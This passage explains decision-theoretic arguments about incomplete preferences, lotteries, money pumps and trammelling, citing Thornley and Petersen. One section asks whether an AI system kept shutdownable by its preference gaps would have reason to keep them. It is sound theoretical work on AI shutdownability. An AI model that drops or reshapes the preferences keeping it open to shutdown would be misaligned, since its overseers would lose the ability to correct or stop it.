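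A commenter replied that such an agent would be open to a pump made of lotteries. After the woman gives up A+, the trader could offer her a choice between two tickets. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of the album and a 10 per cent chance of the plain egg, and the second reverses the odds. If she had no view about shifting probability between the album and the egg, she might take the second ticket and would very probably end up with A. The Caprice Rule protects her by forbidding the second ticket, which averages (9, 1), level with A+ on the family ranking and below it on the market ranking. She may take the first, which averages (1, 9). But in following the rule she shifts probability from the egg to the album, so during these trades she acts as if she preferred the album, even by the more demanding definition.

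Thornley thinks it matters greatly whether money pumps lead an agent to complete all its preferences in advance or only to settle particular gaps when certain trades come up. The two friends' contract over pizza toppings settled gaps in advance, whereas the policy of not choosing anything worse than what one has turned down settles them later, and only when necessary. If someone offers the woman A+ again after she has taken the album, she may accept it, and she still has a preference gap between the album and a holiday.

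One commenter compares this with lazy evaluation in computing, where a program works out a value only when something needs it. On that comparison, the Caprice Rule also leads to complete preferences, only more slowly. Thornley accepts that an agent could end up with complete preferences, but only after choosing among a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. In the meantime, an agent that settled gaps as they arose could not be relied on to choose the same way between the egg and the album in every isolated offer, whereas one that had completed its preferences in advance could.

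Petersen gives some limits on trammelling for agents that discover options they had never considered. If an agent only discovers new routes to options it already knew about, its choices are no more restricted than before, but discovering new options can restrict them. If the woman gives up A+ and is then unexpectedly offered A, she can avoid a dominated result only by keeping the album, and Petersen agrees that this is trammelling.

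To bound the effect, Petersen sorts options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many new options turn up, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes, because the best option in each class is never ruled out. If eggs and albums formed two such classes, the woman could always choose freely between the best egg and the best album.

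That result assumes that comparability is transitive, which fails in the woman's case if the sweetenings can be large. She can compare the egg and $10 with the plain egg, and she prefers the egg and $10 to the album, but she cannot compare the plain egg with the album. The two classes therefore merge, and the bound no longer applies. Since most defenders of gaps accept that a large enough improvement to one option makes it preferred to the other, the bound covers fewer ordinary gaps than it first seems to. Petersen also has a more modest result that still holds, which is that the agent remains free to choose among options it cannot compare with one another, as long as it prefers nothing else to any of them.

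### Whether an agent would keep its gaps

An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences. If it prefers X to Y and somebody offers to reverse this, it should decline, because the change would make it choose Y over X, which is worse by its present preferences. Thornley concedes that this reasoning does not carry over to gaps. If an agent with a gap between X and Y comes to prefer X, it will choose X when offered both, and it has no reason to object to that now because it does not prefer Y to X. He calls this a serious limitation of his proposal, since an AI system that stayed shutdownable because of its gaps would have no evident reason to keep them.

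Thornley mentions two possible remedies. The first is an argument by the philosopher Tim L. Williamson that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, because filling them would lead the agent to choose between other options in ways that look bad from its present point of view. Thornley was not convinced by the short version of the argument and had not yet read the longer one. The second is to train a system to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake, but he would not want to rely on this.

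The two rankings suggest that an agent has reason to resist some ways of filling its gaps, but not all. If the woman came to prefer A to B and B to A+, these preferences would form a cycle with her old preference for A+ over A. The classic money pump could then exploit her, so she should refuse that change. But if she adopted a fixed weight, such as 0.42 or 0.55, she would never choose an option that was worse on both rankings than another she had, so none of her later choices would go against her present preferences.

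An agent with no reason to resist losing its preference gaps may still have no reason to agree to it. Wentworth thinks it significant that the agent in Thornley's counterexamples never prefers to keep its gaps. Petersen can answer that it never prefers to lose them either, because an agent that plans well already avoids every result it would regret. A small bribe may not be enough to change this. Suppose the woman would choose between A+ and B by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average of (5.5, 5.5), and the trader offers her ten cents to become a person who always favours the album. If each dollar is worth a point on both rankings, accepting would leave her at (0.1, 10.1). That is worse than the coin toss on one ranking and better on the other, so she may decline.

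A cleverer trader could still get her to give up her gap for ten cents. He could offer to toss the coin himself and give her a lasting preference for the egg if it lands heads and for the album if it lands tails, paying her the ten cents either way. For the choice between A+ and B, her prospects would be the same as before plus ten cents, or (5.6, 5.6), which is better on both rankings. If no other choices were at stake, she would prefer to accept.
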